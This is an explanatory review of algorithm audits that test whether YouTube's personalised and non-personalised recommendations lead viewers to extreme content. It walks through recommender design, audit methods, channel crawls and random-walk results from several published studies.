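# Personalised and non-personalised recommendations as sources of exposure to extreme content: what audits with and without a user's history have found

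## How recommendations are made and what an audit can switch off

A recommender system is software that searches a catalogue too large to browse and selects the few items a platform shows each person. On YouTube, it fills the homepage and the column of suggestions beside each video. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building it, wrote for YouTube in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that it drives more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. Since the late 2010s, journalists and researchers have accused recommender systems of leading people toward extreme material, such as white-nationalist channels, Holocaust denial and conspiracy theories.

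Recommendations might lead viewers to extreme material in two ways. The platform may record what a person has watched and suggest more of it, perhaps in stronger doses. A suggestion that depends on data about the particular viewer is a personalised recommendation. Alternatively, the platform may use the behaviour of its whole audience to link videos, and offer the same links to anyone who opens a given video. A suggestion that depends only on the item on screen, general popularity and coarse facts such as country and language is a non-personalised recommendation. Clearing a viewing history should help a good deal if personalised recommendations are responsible, but hardly at all if non-personalised ones are. To find out which are responsible, researchers run algorithm audits, in which they feed a system controlled inputs, record its outputs and infer how it behaves.

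### The "rabbit hole" claim

Tufekci (2018) brought the accusation that YouTube radicalises its viewers to a wide public in a New York Times essay, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. She reported that after she watched Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, YouTube began to suggest and automatically play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denials. She then opened another account, watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, followed the suggestions, and before long reached videos blaming the US government for the attacks of 11 September. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube "leads viewers down a rabbit hole of extremism" and attributed this to Google's advertising business, which earns more the longer people stay. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption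 Dynamics* (2026) places her among the earliest to consider platforms' role in radicalisation.

Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific, though he added that a Wall Street Journal investigation had come to similar conclusions. Its results fit either of the two explanations, because neither account stayed free of a history. Her first account already had one, and her second started empty but acquired one as she watched. On the second she also moved from video to video by following suggestions, so the history and the starting point changed together. Her essay contains both explanations. She supposes that people in general are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with, which is a pattern in everyone's behaviour. She also describes a loop between the system and one person when she compares YouTube to a restaurant whose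 diners come to crave ever sweeter food.

### From billions of videos to a short list

No model can score every video on YouTube each time somebody opens a page, so the site selects recommendations in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a candidate generation stage, which cuts the catalogue down to a manageable pool, and a ranking stage, which puts the pool in order. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), large platforms generally share this architecture and add further layers for safety and content policy.

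*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube now scores a video. A large model predicts the probability that the viewer will click on, save or dismiss the video, and the expected watch time. A second component, the policy, uses these predictions to choose what to show, with the aim of maximising a reward defined by the engineers. None of the predictions the paper lists measures how extreme a video is, so an extreme video's ranking rises or falls with the viewer's predicted response unless a policy layer intervenes.

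The source of the candidates matters more for this subject. The classic method is collaborative filtering, which uses the behaviour of many users to infer which items belong together. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a Google research demonstration, describes the usual way to find related videos, which is to count how many people watched a candidate right after the video in question. *Up Next* (Bendersky, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues, 2014) describes a slightly looser version that uses a "co-view graph", in which each video is a node and a link joins two videos if people often watch them in the same session. The suggestions beside a video are its near neighbours in that graph.

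Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people watch a video about preserving vegetables, and that 400 of them go on in the same session to a video predicting the collapse of society, more than go on to any other video. The link between the two is now strong, so a first-time visitor who opens the vegetable video will probably find the collapse video near the top of the suggestions. Nobody at the platform decided that the two belong together, and the platform has no data on the visitor. The suggestion is non-personalised, but it still reflects what earlier viewers watched.

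Bendersky and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the method. Videos with few views have sparse, noisy co-view data, so the method can find spurious neighbours for them, or none. It can also make popular videos more popular, because it suggests videos that people already watch together. A small, devoted audience could therefore determine most of the links around an obscure video. To address these weaknesses, Bendersky and colleagues also matched videos by topic. But they weighted a video's topics partly by how often those topics occurred among the videos people watched alongside it, so the topic matching still depended partly on collective viewing behaviour.

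The co-watching signal remains in the newer systems. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemini language model to pick candidates for YouTube, where it is now in use. They gave each video a short code computed from its content, and trained the coding model to give similar codes to videos that often appear together in people's viewing. One of their tests comes close to a non-personalised recommender because they removed the watch history from the model's input. The model's ten guesses from a catalogue of billions still included the right video 14.4 percent of the time. When they also left the co-watching signal out of the codes, the figure fell to 12.6 percent.

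In normal operation, the recommender also uses the viewer's own history. The version of the model that He and colleagues trained to suggest the next video used roughly the 100 most recent watches, some features of the user, and the features of the video on screen. *TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns watch histories and search queries into a compact profile of each user. The system is trained to predict what that person will watch over the following 24 hours, and YouTube's ranking models use the profile as an input. It had been running on all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months when the paper was written.

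Personalised suggestions also depend on other viewers' behaviour. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis. If other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, YouTube may suggest jazz to that viewer, even if they have never played a jazz video on the site. Both kinds of recommendation therefore use other people's behaviour, but personalisation also matches that behaviour to the viewer's own history.

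### Homepage, up next and channel pages

How much a user's history affects a recommendation depends on where it appears. Homepage recommendations appear on the opening page, before the visitor has chosen anything, and YouTube states on its help page *How YouTube recommendations work* that they rely primarily on watch history. Up-next recommendations appear beside or after a video and depend mainly on the video that is playing.

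The up-next panel draws on both the current video and the viewer's history. Goodrow describes the panel beside a video about the COVID-19 vaccine as a mixture of explainers from established news outlets, which follow from the video, and a comedy sketch or a TEDx talk on an unrelated subject, which follow from the viewer's history. An auditor who records that panel for a real user collects both kinds and has no label to tell them apart.

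Channel recommendations link one channel to others. They naturally start from the channel on display, but YouTube warns that certain shelves on channel pages may also reflect the viewer's interests. Researchers draw the video or channel links they collect as a recommendation graph, in which each video or channel is a node with arrows to those the platform recommends beside it. The company's internal co-view graph is one input to these recommendations, while the recommendation graph shows what outsiders can see of the output after ranking and policy layers have been applied.

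A finding about one of these places may therefore not hold for another, so careful auditors treat them separately. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, stored homepage suggestions, search results, autoplayed videos and the sidebar as four separate sources.

### What an auditor can remove

YouTube's fact sheet *How YouTube recommends videos* groups the inputs to its recommendations in a way that shows fairly well what an outsider can control. Personal activity consists of a user's subscriptions and their watch and search history, on Google as well as YouTube. Context means location, language and time of day. Video performance covers whether viewers in general click on a video, how long they stay and whether they say they liked it. YouTube uses the last group to reduce recommendations of content it regards as harmful.

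Personal activity is the only input an auditor can remove. A user can clear or pause the histories, or browse in Incognito mode. A thorough auditor also has to delete likes and "not interested" clicks, according to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*. An auditor can only hold context constant, by running every test from the same place, in the same language and at the same hour. No setting lets an outsider remove the effect of video performance, which comes from other people's use of YouTube.

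Many audits therefore use a sock puppet, an automated browser or account that poses as a user. It has no history unless the auditor trains it, which in this literature means having it watch chosen videos until the platform infers a preference. That history persists, so the Kyrgyzstan team used each puppet only once. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that the method is attractive because no real person's activity obscures the algorithm's baseline. The same paper notes that YouTube has since closed the programming interface that made many of the earlier studies possible.

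A watch history is the record that an account or a browser has built up, and cookies may still identify a browser whose user never signs in. Auditors often treat "logged out", meaning not signed in to an account, as equivalent to "no history", but researchers have had to test how far logging out removes personalisation.

### The question as a two-by-two table

An audit of up-next recommendations can vary the viewer's history and the seed video, which is the one the auditor opens first and collects suggestions from. In the simplest case, the viewer has either no history or some particular history *h*, and the seed is either neutral or extreme, which gives four situations. E(h, s) is the share of recommendations that lead to extreme content, given history *h* and seed *s*. The figures below are invented.

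| | Neutral seed | Extreme seed |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1% | 8% |
| With history | 3% | 14% |

The history effect is E(h, s) − E(none, s), the difference between two viewers who open the same video. Here it is 2 points for the neutral seed (3 − 1) and 6 points for the extreme one (14 − 8). The seed effect is E(none, extreme) − E(none, neutral), the difference that the starting video makes to a viewer without a history, and it comes to 7 points. The same comparison for the viewer with a history gives 11. The two factors do not simply add up, and the amount by which they fail to is the interaction:

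[E(h, extreme) − E(none, extreme)] − [E(h, neutral) − E(none, neutral)] = 6 − 2 = 4 points.

Subtracting the seed effects (11 − 7) gives the same 4. This history adds 4 more points beside an extreme video than beside a neutral one.

Because the seed and the history interact, there is no single figure for how much personalisation contributes. Between the top left cell and the bottom right one, the extreme share rises by 13 points. The seed alone accounts for 7 of them and the history alone for 2, while the remaining 4 appear only when both are present. People can therefore attribute either 2 or 6 points to personalisation, depending on whether they want to play down its role or emphasise it by including the 4 points from the interaction.

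The choice of scale can also mislead. History raises the share of extreme suggestions from 8 to 14 percent beside the extreme video and from 1 to 3 percent beside the neutral one. The increase is larger beside the extreme video in percentage points (6 against 2), but larger beside the neutral video as a ratio (a tripling against a rise of three quarters). A headline saying that history makes extreme suggestions "three times as likely" could rest on a change from 1 percent to 3.

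A history of white-nationalist videos and a history of cookery videos are different values of *h*, and a history effect can be negative. For example, a person who watches mostly mainstream news might see fewer extreme suggestions beside an extreme video than a viewer with no history would. An audit that uses only viewers without a history fills only the top row. It can measure the seed effect, which personalisation cannot have caused, but it cannot measure the history effect.

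The homepage has no seed, so the table has only one column there. According to YouTube's help page, a visitor with watch history switched off and no significant earlier history now sees a search bar and a menu on the homepage, but no recommended videos. An audit therefore cannot compute a share for the viewer without a history, which leaves a gap in that column.

### Clicks, definitions and dates

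Any such table is harder to interpret once it contains real studies, because the results also depend on what people choose to click, what the researchers count as extreme, and when they collected the data.

E counts suggestions on a screen. A suggestion that nobody clicks exposes the viewer only to a title and a thumbnail. Clicks also link the table's rows to its columns, because each click adds to the history and supplies the next seed. A person who likes extreme videos will end up in the bottom right cell without much help. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* reports that later work called the resulting puzzle the "amplification paradox": audits suggest that recommenders promote extreme content, but records of real viewing show that people seldom watch it unless it already suits them. The table does not include the further comparison needed to tell whether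 the recommender adds anything to what such people would have watched anyway.

Extreme content has no agreed definition. It means material from channels or accounts that a study classed as extremist, far-right, conspiratorial or similar, and these classes differ between studies. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles on recommenders and found the terminology highly fragmented. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022), which covers studies of YouTube, includes one on extremism that classified conspiracy videos as extremist. It also describes a label, the "Alternative Influence Network", that ranges from white nationalists to people who call themselves conservatives or libertarians. A wide label raises the share of extreme content in every cell. It can also change the seed effect, because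 popular commentators have many more viewers to generate links than obscure extremists do.

YouTube changed its recommendation system midway through the period the audits cover. *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019) reports that on 25 January 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed feature on the subject, the company promised to act on "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules but do not. YouTube's announcement, *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, gave as examples phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about 11 September. YouTube would recommend such videos less often, starting with a very small set in the United States. The videos would stay on the site, in search results and in recommendations to the channels' subscribers.

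Outside evaluators rate sample videos, up to nine of them for each video, and YouTube trains models on their consensus to label the rest. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that US views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half. It also said the company planned to put more authoritative sources, such as large news channels, beside these videos. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019) reported over 30 changes since January and a 70 percent average drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. That figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January. According to the fact sheet, the changes had reached every market by March 2021.

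The company measured the 70 percent drop itself, using a category it defines and excluding subscribers. A white-nationalist channel that keeps within the rules may or may not count as borderline. A study by Faddoul and colleagues, as described by Yesilada and Lewandowsky, gives some outside support for the direction of the change. It found that conspiracy recommendations declined over time, although a viewer who started from a conspiracy video could still get more of them.

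This kind of demotion applies to a video no matter who is watching, so it should reduce exposure in both rows of the table. But because subscribers are exempt, an account that subscribes to borderline channels can keep receiving their videos while an anonymous visitor sees fewer. The gap between the rows may therefore widen even if YouTube did not change personal ranking. An audit from 2018 and one from 2021 may produce different estimates of how much a user's history matters, and both may be correct.

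Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed the evidence shortly after these changes. They searched the literature at the end of 2020, screened 1,187 studies and kept 23, published from 2013 to 2021. Fourteen implicated the recommender in leading users to problematic content, a category that ranged from extremism to videos unsafe for children. Seven gave mixed results, and two did not implicate it. These counts give every study equal weight, because the reviewers assumed equal quality and found the designs too varied to pool. The counts also provide little evidence about personalisation, because only four of the 23 studies built up accounts with search and watch histories. Most of the others started from seed videos and followed the links with no history.

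## Anonymous crawls of YouTube's links between channels

To follow recommendations without a user's history, researchers usually write a crawler, a program that opens a page, copies the suggestions on it, then does the same for the suggested pages. They combine the results into a recommendation graph and measure how easily one part of it leads to another. A crawl covers only the top row of the two-by-two table.

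### An early crawl from extreme-right channels

O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2013), in *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble*, started from YouTube links that extreme-right accounts had posted on Twitter. These links led to 26,460 channels in an English-language set and 3,046 in a German one. For up to 50 videos from each channel, they used YouTube's programming interface to find the ten most related videos and the channels that had uploaded them. They used software to sort the channels into topics by the words in their titles, descriptions and keywords, then assigned the topics to categories such as neo-Nazi, anti-Islam, populist or sport. They dropped the English-language channels that had no clear topic, about a third of the set. The remaining channels included 6,573 extreme-right starting points, and the German set had another 1,123.

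Extreme-right categories outweighed all others among both the top-ranked related channels and the top ten. The most common category was the starting channel's own. In both languages, 94 percent of the starting channels appeared in the top ten related channels of another extreme-right starting channel, so a visitor who kept following these links would tend to keep returning to the same channels.

All of these starting points were already extreme, so the study cannot show how anyone reaches extreme content from mainstream videos such as cookery or the evening news. Its categories were also broad. In *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*, a later version of the same work, O'Callaghan, Green and colleagues counted the UK Independence Party and even the Occupy movement as populist. They also anticipated the objection that a system which suggests neo-Nazi music beside neo-Nazi music is working correctly.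 They accepted this up to a point, but replied that the system still has political effects because it narrows what its users see.

A later German crawl, *The homogeneity of right-wing populist and radical content in YouTube recommendations*, added a comparison by starting from ten right-wing populist videos and ten politically neutral ones. It covered 1,663 videos, two levels deep, and again found the recommendations highly homogeneous. But testing the "rabbit hole" claim, that viewers move from milder to more extreme material, requires sorting channels into several levels of extremity.

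### Four groups of channels

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 349 channels into four groups. The 84 Alt-right channels, which represent extreme content in the study, promote white supremacist ideas such as a state for white people only. The 112 Alt-lite channels disown white supremacy but often flirt with its themes. Another 85 belong to the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, including Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The other 68 belong to media outlets such as Vox and the Guardian.

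Two of the researchers did most of the labelling. They agreed at first on about 76 percent of the channels and settled the rest by discussion. They reserved the Alt-right label for the most extreme channels, so the study's definition of extreme content is narrow.

The sampling method probably affected the results. The team found its first channels through published lists and keyword searches, then added relevant channels that these linked to, including through YouTube's own recommendations. They repeated this step once. A channel that few others linked to was less likely to enter the sample, so the three political groups are probably better connected than a random selection of such channels would be. The media outlets came from a separate list.

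From May to July 2019, crawlers visited the channels without logging in. They used VPNs to appear to be in seven locations: three in the United States, two in Canada, one in Switzerland and one in Brazil. They visited the channels in random order, in case one visit influenced the next. Over 22 rounds they collected 14,283 channel recommendations, which YouTube showed on a channel's own page. Over 19 rounds they collected 2,474,044 video recommendations, which it showed beside the channel's videos. The crawl took place after YouTube made its first changes to reduce recommendations of borderline videos, in January 2019.

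The researchers built one graph from each kind of recommendation, with channels as the nodes in both. They pooled all the rounds and gave each link a weight:

weight of A → B = recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A

If the crawlers copied 200 recommendations from channel A and 50 of them led to channel B, the link from A to B has a weight of 0.25. The weights of all links leaving a channel add up to 1. Recommendations to channels outside the sample all go to one extra node called "Other".

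### What the group averages show

The paper gives the average destinations of the links from each group. For channel recommendations they are as follows, in percent, with a column of totals added:

| From | I.D.W. | Alt-lite | Alt-right | Media | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.D.W. | 52.78 | 22.88 | 0 | 3.12 | 21.23 | 100.01 |
| Alt-lite | 13.69 | 55.15 | 3.38 | 2.82 | 24.96 | 100.00 |
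| Alt-right | 25.73 | 42.94 | 25.73 | 1.35 | 21.08 | 116.83 |
| Media | 4.94 | 4.36 | 0 | 28.78 | 61.92 | 100.00 |

The shares in the Alt-right row add up to far more than 100 percent, so the row must contain an error. The figure 25.73 appears twice, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Replacing it with 8.90 would bring the row to 100. The share of Alt-lite links that lead to the Alt-right also differs between the paper's text, which has 3.08 percent, and the table, which has 3.38. The table is probably right, because the Alt-lite row adds up to exactly 100 with 3.38.

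Within the sample, the Alt-lite was the only other group with channel links to the Alt-right. The I.D.W. and the media had none.

The paper's best evidence that the structure of the graph matters is in the rows for video recommendations, which all add up. They show how much the starting point affects what a visitor without a history is recommended. Of the video links from Alt-right channels, 8.55 percent led to Alt-right channels, compared with 0.13 percent of those from Alt-lite channels, 0.03 percent of those from I.D.W. channels and none of those from media channels.

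### Five random steps

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated random walks to find out where the links lead over several clicks. Each walk started at a channel in a chosen group, picked with probability proportional to its number of subscribers. It then took up to five steps, each along a link out of the current channel, chosen with probability equal to the link's weight. The team ran 10,000 walks from each group.

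Their main measure is a group's reachability at step *k*, the share of walks that have visited at least one of the group's channels by that step. A walk that visits an Alt-right channel at step 2 and returns to the Alt-lite at step 3 still counts toward the Alt-right's reachability at step 5.

In the channel graph, a walk stopped if it reached "Other" or a channel with no recommendations. About 4 percent of walks from the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel within five steps, compared with about 1.5 percent of walks from the I.D.W. The Alt-lite was much easier to reach, and a quarter of walks from the I.D.W. reached it. Of the walks from the media, 2.5 percent reached the I.D.W. and slightly under 1 percent reached the Alt-lite.

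In the video graph, about 0.05 percent of the walks from the Alt-lite reached an Alt-right channel, a rate 80 times lower than in the channel graph. This is about five walks in 10,000, and a rerun could easily have produced three or eight. In mid-2019, then, an anonymous visitor could occasionally reach the Alt-right through the links on channel pages, but almost never through the suggestions beside videos.

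### Why the averages and the walks disagree

The group averages can be used to check the figure of 4 percent. Suppose every Alt-lite channel were average, with 3.38 percent of its links leading to the Alt-right and 55.15 percent to the Alt-lite. The chance of meeting the Alt-right at the first step is 3.38 percent. To meet it at the second step, the walker must first stay in the Alt-lite, so the chance is 0.5515 × 3.38, or 1.86 percent. Continuing in the same way for five steps gives

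3.38 + 1.86 + 1.03 + 0.57 + 0.31 = 7.15 percent.

Allowing for detours through the Intellectual Dark Web and the media raises the simple model's estimate to about 7.6 percent, but the simulation's result was about 4 percent. With 10,000 walks, chance would move that result by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so some part of the simple model must be wrong.

The most likely cause is its assumption that the walker is always at an average channel. The table appears to count every channel in a group equally, but the walks start mostly from the big ones. In an invented example, one Alt-lite channel has 900,000 subscribers and sends 1 percent of its links to the Alt-right, while another has 100,000 subscribers and sends 6 percent. The plain average is 3.5 percent, but a walker whose starting channel is chosen in proportion to subscribers has only a 1.5 percent chance (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6)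 of moving to the Alt-right on the first step.

The paper's results contain a sign of this. On average, 22.88 percent of an I.D.W. channel's links go to the Alt-lite, yet a walk from the I.D.W. has only about a 10 percent chance of being in the Alt-lite after one step. Detours can't explain a gap after a single step, so the walks must tend to start from channels that link to the Alt-lite less than average, or from channels with no recommendations, which end the walk but do not affect the averages. If popular channels also receive more links, the walker will keep landing on them at later steps. Lowering the chance per step from 3.38 to 1.9 percent would be enough to bring the simple model's result down to 4 percent.

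In the video graph the mismatch is much larger. More than three quarters of the video links from every group went to "Other", including 81.47 percent of those from the Alt-lite. The researchers judged this too many and did not let the walker follow them, which inflates the results. For the average Alt-lite channel, 0.13 percent of all links lead to the Alt-right, but this rises to 0.70 percent of the links the walker may take (0.13 ÷ 18.53). If the walker could have left the sample, about four in five walks from the Alt-lite would have ended at the first step. The researchers therefore call the channel walk more realistic and give it more weight.

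Even so, 0.70 percent for a single step is 14 times the 0.05 percent that the simulation found over five steps. Subscriber numbers could explain the difference if nearly all the video links to the Alt-right came from small Alt-lite channels. So could a mistake in one of the published figures, and the group averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Both walks may also undercount extreme channels, because "Other" may contain some that the team never labelled.

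### The people who commented

Most of the paper's evidence for radicalisation comes from a separate study of commenters, which did not use the recommendation graph. The team collected 72 million comments by almost 6 million users. They identified users who had commented only on milder channels in a given period, then checked whether those users commented on Alt-right videos in later years.

Of the people who had commented only on the Alt-lite or the Intellectual Dark Web (I.D.W.) in 2017, the team could trace 619,501 in 2018. About 12 percent of them commented on at least one Alt-right video that year, compared with 3.6 percent of people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40 percent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the Alt-lite or the I.D.W.

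The comments do not show how these people arrived. They may have followed recommendations, used the search box, clicked a link on another site or seen a host in a debate, since hosts from the different groups often appear on one another's shows. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into why the pathways exist.

People also moved in the other direction. Of the users who had commented only on Alt-right videos in 2017 and whom the team could trace in 2018, 45 percent commented on Alt-lite videos in 2018 and 54 percent on media channels. These figures are not directly comparable with the 12 percent, because the Alt-lite and the media have far larger audiences than the Alt-right. They do suggest that "pipeline" is a poor description, since it implies a one-way flow.

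The migration might have caused the links, since recommendations draw on co-viewing data. The comments date back to 2006, but the recommendations are a snapshot from the summer of 2019, so the paper cannot show whether the migration or the links came first.

### A network that is the same for everyone

*How YouTube helps to unite the Right* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2018) makes the most direct case against non-personalised recommendations. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch started with 1,356 channels: 329 from the right, 234 from the left, 543 belonging to parties and politicians, and the 250 most popular mainstream channels in the United States. They added 2,977 channels that the owners of these channels had chosen to recommend, then followed YouTube's own channel recommendations for three steps, which produced a network of 13,529 channels.

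Software grouped the channels into communities by how they linked to one another. It put Fox News and Republican Party channels in the same community as Alex Jones, a conspiracy theorist whose channel YouTube later removed. A second, closely connected community included white nationalists such as Richard Spencer and David Duke. In Brookings' *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities*, the same two researchers also describe a German network of 8,000 channels. Its only political community included the country's established parties, but the most recommended channels belonged to a Holocaust denier, a Russian state broadcaster and the far-right party AfD.

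They conclude that an algorithm can learn to promote radical content without personalisation. Their argument depends on channel recommendations at the time being the same for everyone, which YouTube confirmed, according to BuzzFeed News' *How YouTube’s Channel Recommendations Push Users To The Fringe*. A person familiar with the system told the outlet that the recommendations were based on which channels people watched in the same session and on overlap in topic. This is collaborative filtering applied to channels, so if a conservative news channel shared viewers with Jones, every visitor to its page could see Jones recommended.

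Kaiser and Rauchfleisch use the term "digital Matthew effect" for the extra recommendations that already successful channels receive. More than 160 of the 13,529 channels in their network recommended Jones. That is only about 1.2 percent, but presumably a much larger share of the political channels. YouTube may also intervene directly. Logan Paul's channel was among the most recommended until his videos from Japan caused an outcry. It then received fewer recommendations, and the two researchers think YouTube probably demoted it by hand.

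They also measured how closed the communities were, using the E/I index. The index is (E − I) ÷ (E + I), where E is the number of links that leave a community and I is the number that stay inside it. A community with 20 external links and 80 internal ones scores −0.6, and one with only internal links scores −1. In both countries, the communities were much more closed than those in random networks.

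This finding is weaker than it looks because the software groups channels that link densely to one another, so the communities it finds will always be somewhat closed. Closed communities would also keep visitors to music or gaming channels away from far-right channels, as well as keeping visitors to far-right channels among them. The German case is more troubling because the established parties and the Holocaust denier were in the same community, so its closedness would not keep someone who came to watch a mainstream politician away from the denier.

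### How often anyone takes the path

One anonymous route to an extreme channel is enough to show that an algorithm can suggest such channels without knowing anything about the viewer. But a map of links cannot show how often it does so.

BuzzFeed News gives an example in which TEDx's channel page recommended CNN, CNN's recommended Fox News, and Fox News's recommended Alex Jones. If each page lists ten channels and a visitor picks one at random each time, the chance of following this path is 1 in 1,000. Three steps can lead to as many as 1,000 channels, so a much-recommended channel will be within three steps of a great many others. BuzzFeed's source pointed out that the links also lead from fringe channels back to mainstream ones. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch write that a conservative on YouTube is "only one or two clicks away" from the far right, but this distance doesn't measure how often visitors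 make those clicks.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a path exists from large media channels to extreme content. In their five-step random walks, however, slightly under 1 percent of walks from media channels reached the Alt-lite, and about 4 percent of walks from the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right. If a walker enters the Alt-lite at a typical channel, the chance of going from the media through the Alt-lite to the Alt-right is at most about 0.01 × 0.04, or 4 in 10,000. The true figure would be lower, because a walker who reaches the Alt-lite has already used some of the five steps.

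Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reply that low percentages can still mean many views on a site as large as YouTube. Alt-lite videos from 2018 alone had drawn about 1.1 billion views by the time of the study. But video views don't measure visits to a channel's page or clicks on the recommendations there. YouTube later switched off channel recommendations, and according to Kaiser and Rauchfleisch its stated reason was that people barely used them. If so, few people took this route to the Alt-right, though it was the easier of the two. Real viewers also don't click at random. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that people who did not subscribe to extremist channels rarely saw or followed recommendations to them.

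Kaiser and Rauchfleisch also argue that a person who keeps seeing Infowars, Jones's outlet, among the suggestions may come to regard it as a normal part of YouTube, even without clicking on it. This is plausible, but a crawl cannot test it, because it records only what a page suggests, not how many people see the page or what they think of it.

The two researchers are also cautious about blaming the algorithm. They say that the far-right channels already existed, shared viewers and appeared on one another's shows, and that YouTube's recommendations made these connections visible. They believe the recommendations also united groups that would otherwise have been more isolated. The crawl can't establish this, because it doesn't show how much the audiences would have overlapped without the recommendations.

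The results also depend on how channels are categorised. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) sorted nearly 800 political channels by a different scheme and concluded the opposite, that YouTube's recommendations discourage radicalisation.

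## One team's anonymous test and its repeat with viewing histories

Ledwich and Zaitsev used the same kind of evidence as the earlier crawls, the recommendations YouTube shows to a viewer with no history. They posted their paper in December 2019 and published it in the journal First Monday in 2020. They and Anton Laukemper studied the question again in *Radical bubbles on YouTube?* (2022), using bots with watch histories.

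### Sorting 816 channels

The first study covered 816 channels. Each normally needed more than 10,000 subscribers and had to devote over 30 percent of its content to US politics or culture. Ledwich and Zaitsev began with published lists, then followed YouTube's recommendations to find more channels. Like the sample of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, theirs favours channels that others link to.

The two researchers and a volunteer labelled the channels, watching an average of over 60 hours of video each. They had 18 tags to choose from, could give a channel up to four, and kept a tag only if at least two of the three had chosen it. More tags for mainstream media outlets came from outside sources. The researchers then merged all the tags into 13 political groups and left the remaining channels unclassified.

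None of the groups is called extreme, but the White Identitarian and Conspiracy groups come close. The 37 White Identitarian channels take pride in the supposed superiority of white people and Western civilisation, and often promote a state for white people only. The Conspiracy channels regularly promote various conspiracy theories. Both groups probably contain only clear cases, because each channel kept only the tags its labellers agreed on. Agreement was low on some of the harsher tags, such as "Provocateur" and "Revolutionary", and Ledwich and Zaitsev suggest that the labellers hesitated to apply these without consistent evidence.

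The Partisan Right group is much wider. It includes channels that support Donald Trump and criticise only Democrats, so it contains both Fox News and independent commentators such as Candace Owens. A recommendation that leads from a conspiracy channel to any of these channels counts as a move away from the extreme.

### Turning suggestions into traffic

Every day, a program copied the suggestions YouTube placed beside the channels' videos for an anonymous account that had watched nothing. Only YouTube knows how many people see each suggestion, so Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated the number, which they call impressions:

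impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The 10 stands for the top ten suggestions beside a video. If video A has 1,000 views and a fifth of its recorded suggestions lead to video B, the formula gives 2,000 impressions. Adding up the impressions from the videos in one group to those in another gives the traffic between them, and subtracting the traffic in the opposite direction gives the net flow.

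Net flow is a useful measure because a large group does not come out ahead merely by being large. Suppose there are only two groups, with 1 million and 9 million daily views, each view produces ten impressions, and YouTube recommends each group in proportion to its views. The small group sends 90 percent of its 10 million impressions, or 9 million, to the large one. The large group sends 10 percent of its 90 million, also 9 million, to the small one. The net flow is zero, so a net flow toward the large group would mean that YouTube recommended it more than its popularity predicted.

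### The case that YouTube favours the mainstream

The largest group, centre and left-leaning mainstream media, had about 22 million views a day. The largest group outside the mainstream, critics of "social justice" politics such as the podcast host Joe Rogan, had 5.6 million. Of the recommendations beside the mainstream group's videos, 51 percent led to the same group, 18.2 percent to the Partisan Left and 11 percent to the Partisan Right. Ledwich and Zaitsev say both partisan groups consist mainly of mainstream outlets.

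Traffic from the smaller groups flowed toward these three. Conspiracy channels sent the Partisan Right an estimated 5.5 million more impressions a day than they received from it. Fox News received more than half of the recommendations that other channels sent to the Partisan Right. The system disadvantaged White Identitarian and Conspiracy channels most, but it also disadvantaged socialist and social justice channels. Whether a channel belonged to a media company or an independent creator seems to have mattered more than whether it was on the right or the left.

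Ledwich and Zaitsev used these flows to judge four common accusations. They rejected three: that YouTube favours the right, that it exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out, and that it leads mainstream viewers to the extreme right. They found partial support for the fourth, that YouTube keeps viewers of radical content among similar videos. They concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

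The evidence is good for an anonymous viewer who starts from a mainstream video. It also agrees with the video links that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected in the same year, very few of which led to the Alt-right. The two papers reach different conclusions partly because one tests whether any path to the extreme exists and the other measures which way most of the traffic goes, so both can be right. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users, items* (2024) reports that a German sock-puppet audit, which took random walks from nine political topics, also found that YouTube promoted popular and mainstream content over radical content.

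The evidence is weaker for viewers who start from an extreme video. Ledwich and Zaitsev point out that only a very small share of the recommendations beside White Identitarian and Conspiracy videos led to videos in the same group. But these groups are small, so even a small share may be far more than their popularity would predict. If a group has 0.5 percent of all views and receives 5 percent of the recommendations beside its own videos, it is recommended there ten times as often as its popularity would predict.

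Many of the other recommendations beside White Identitarian videos led to channels outside the labelled set. The paper calls these channels "non-political" and treats the traffic to them as a move toward less contentious material. But nobody had checked them all, and the subscriber threshold had excluded most small channels from the start, so some of the unlabelled channels may have been small extremist ones.

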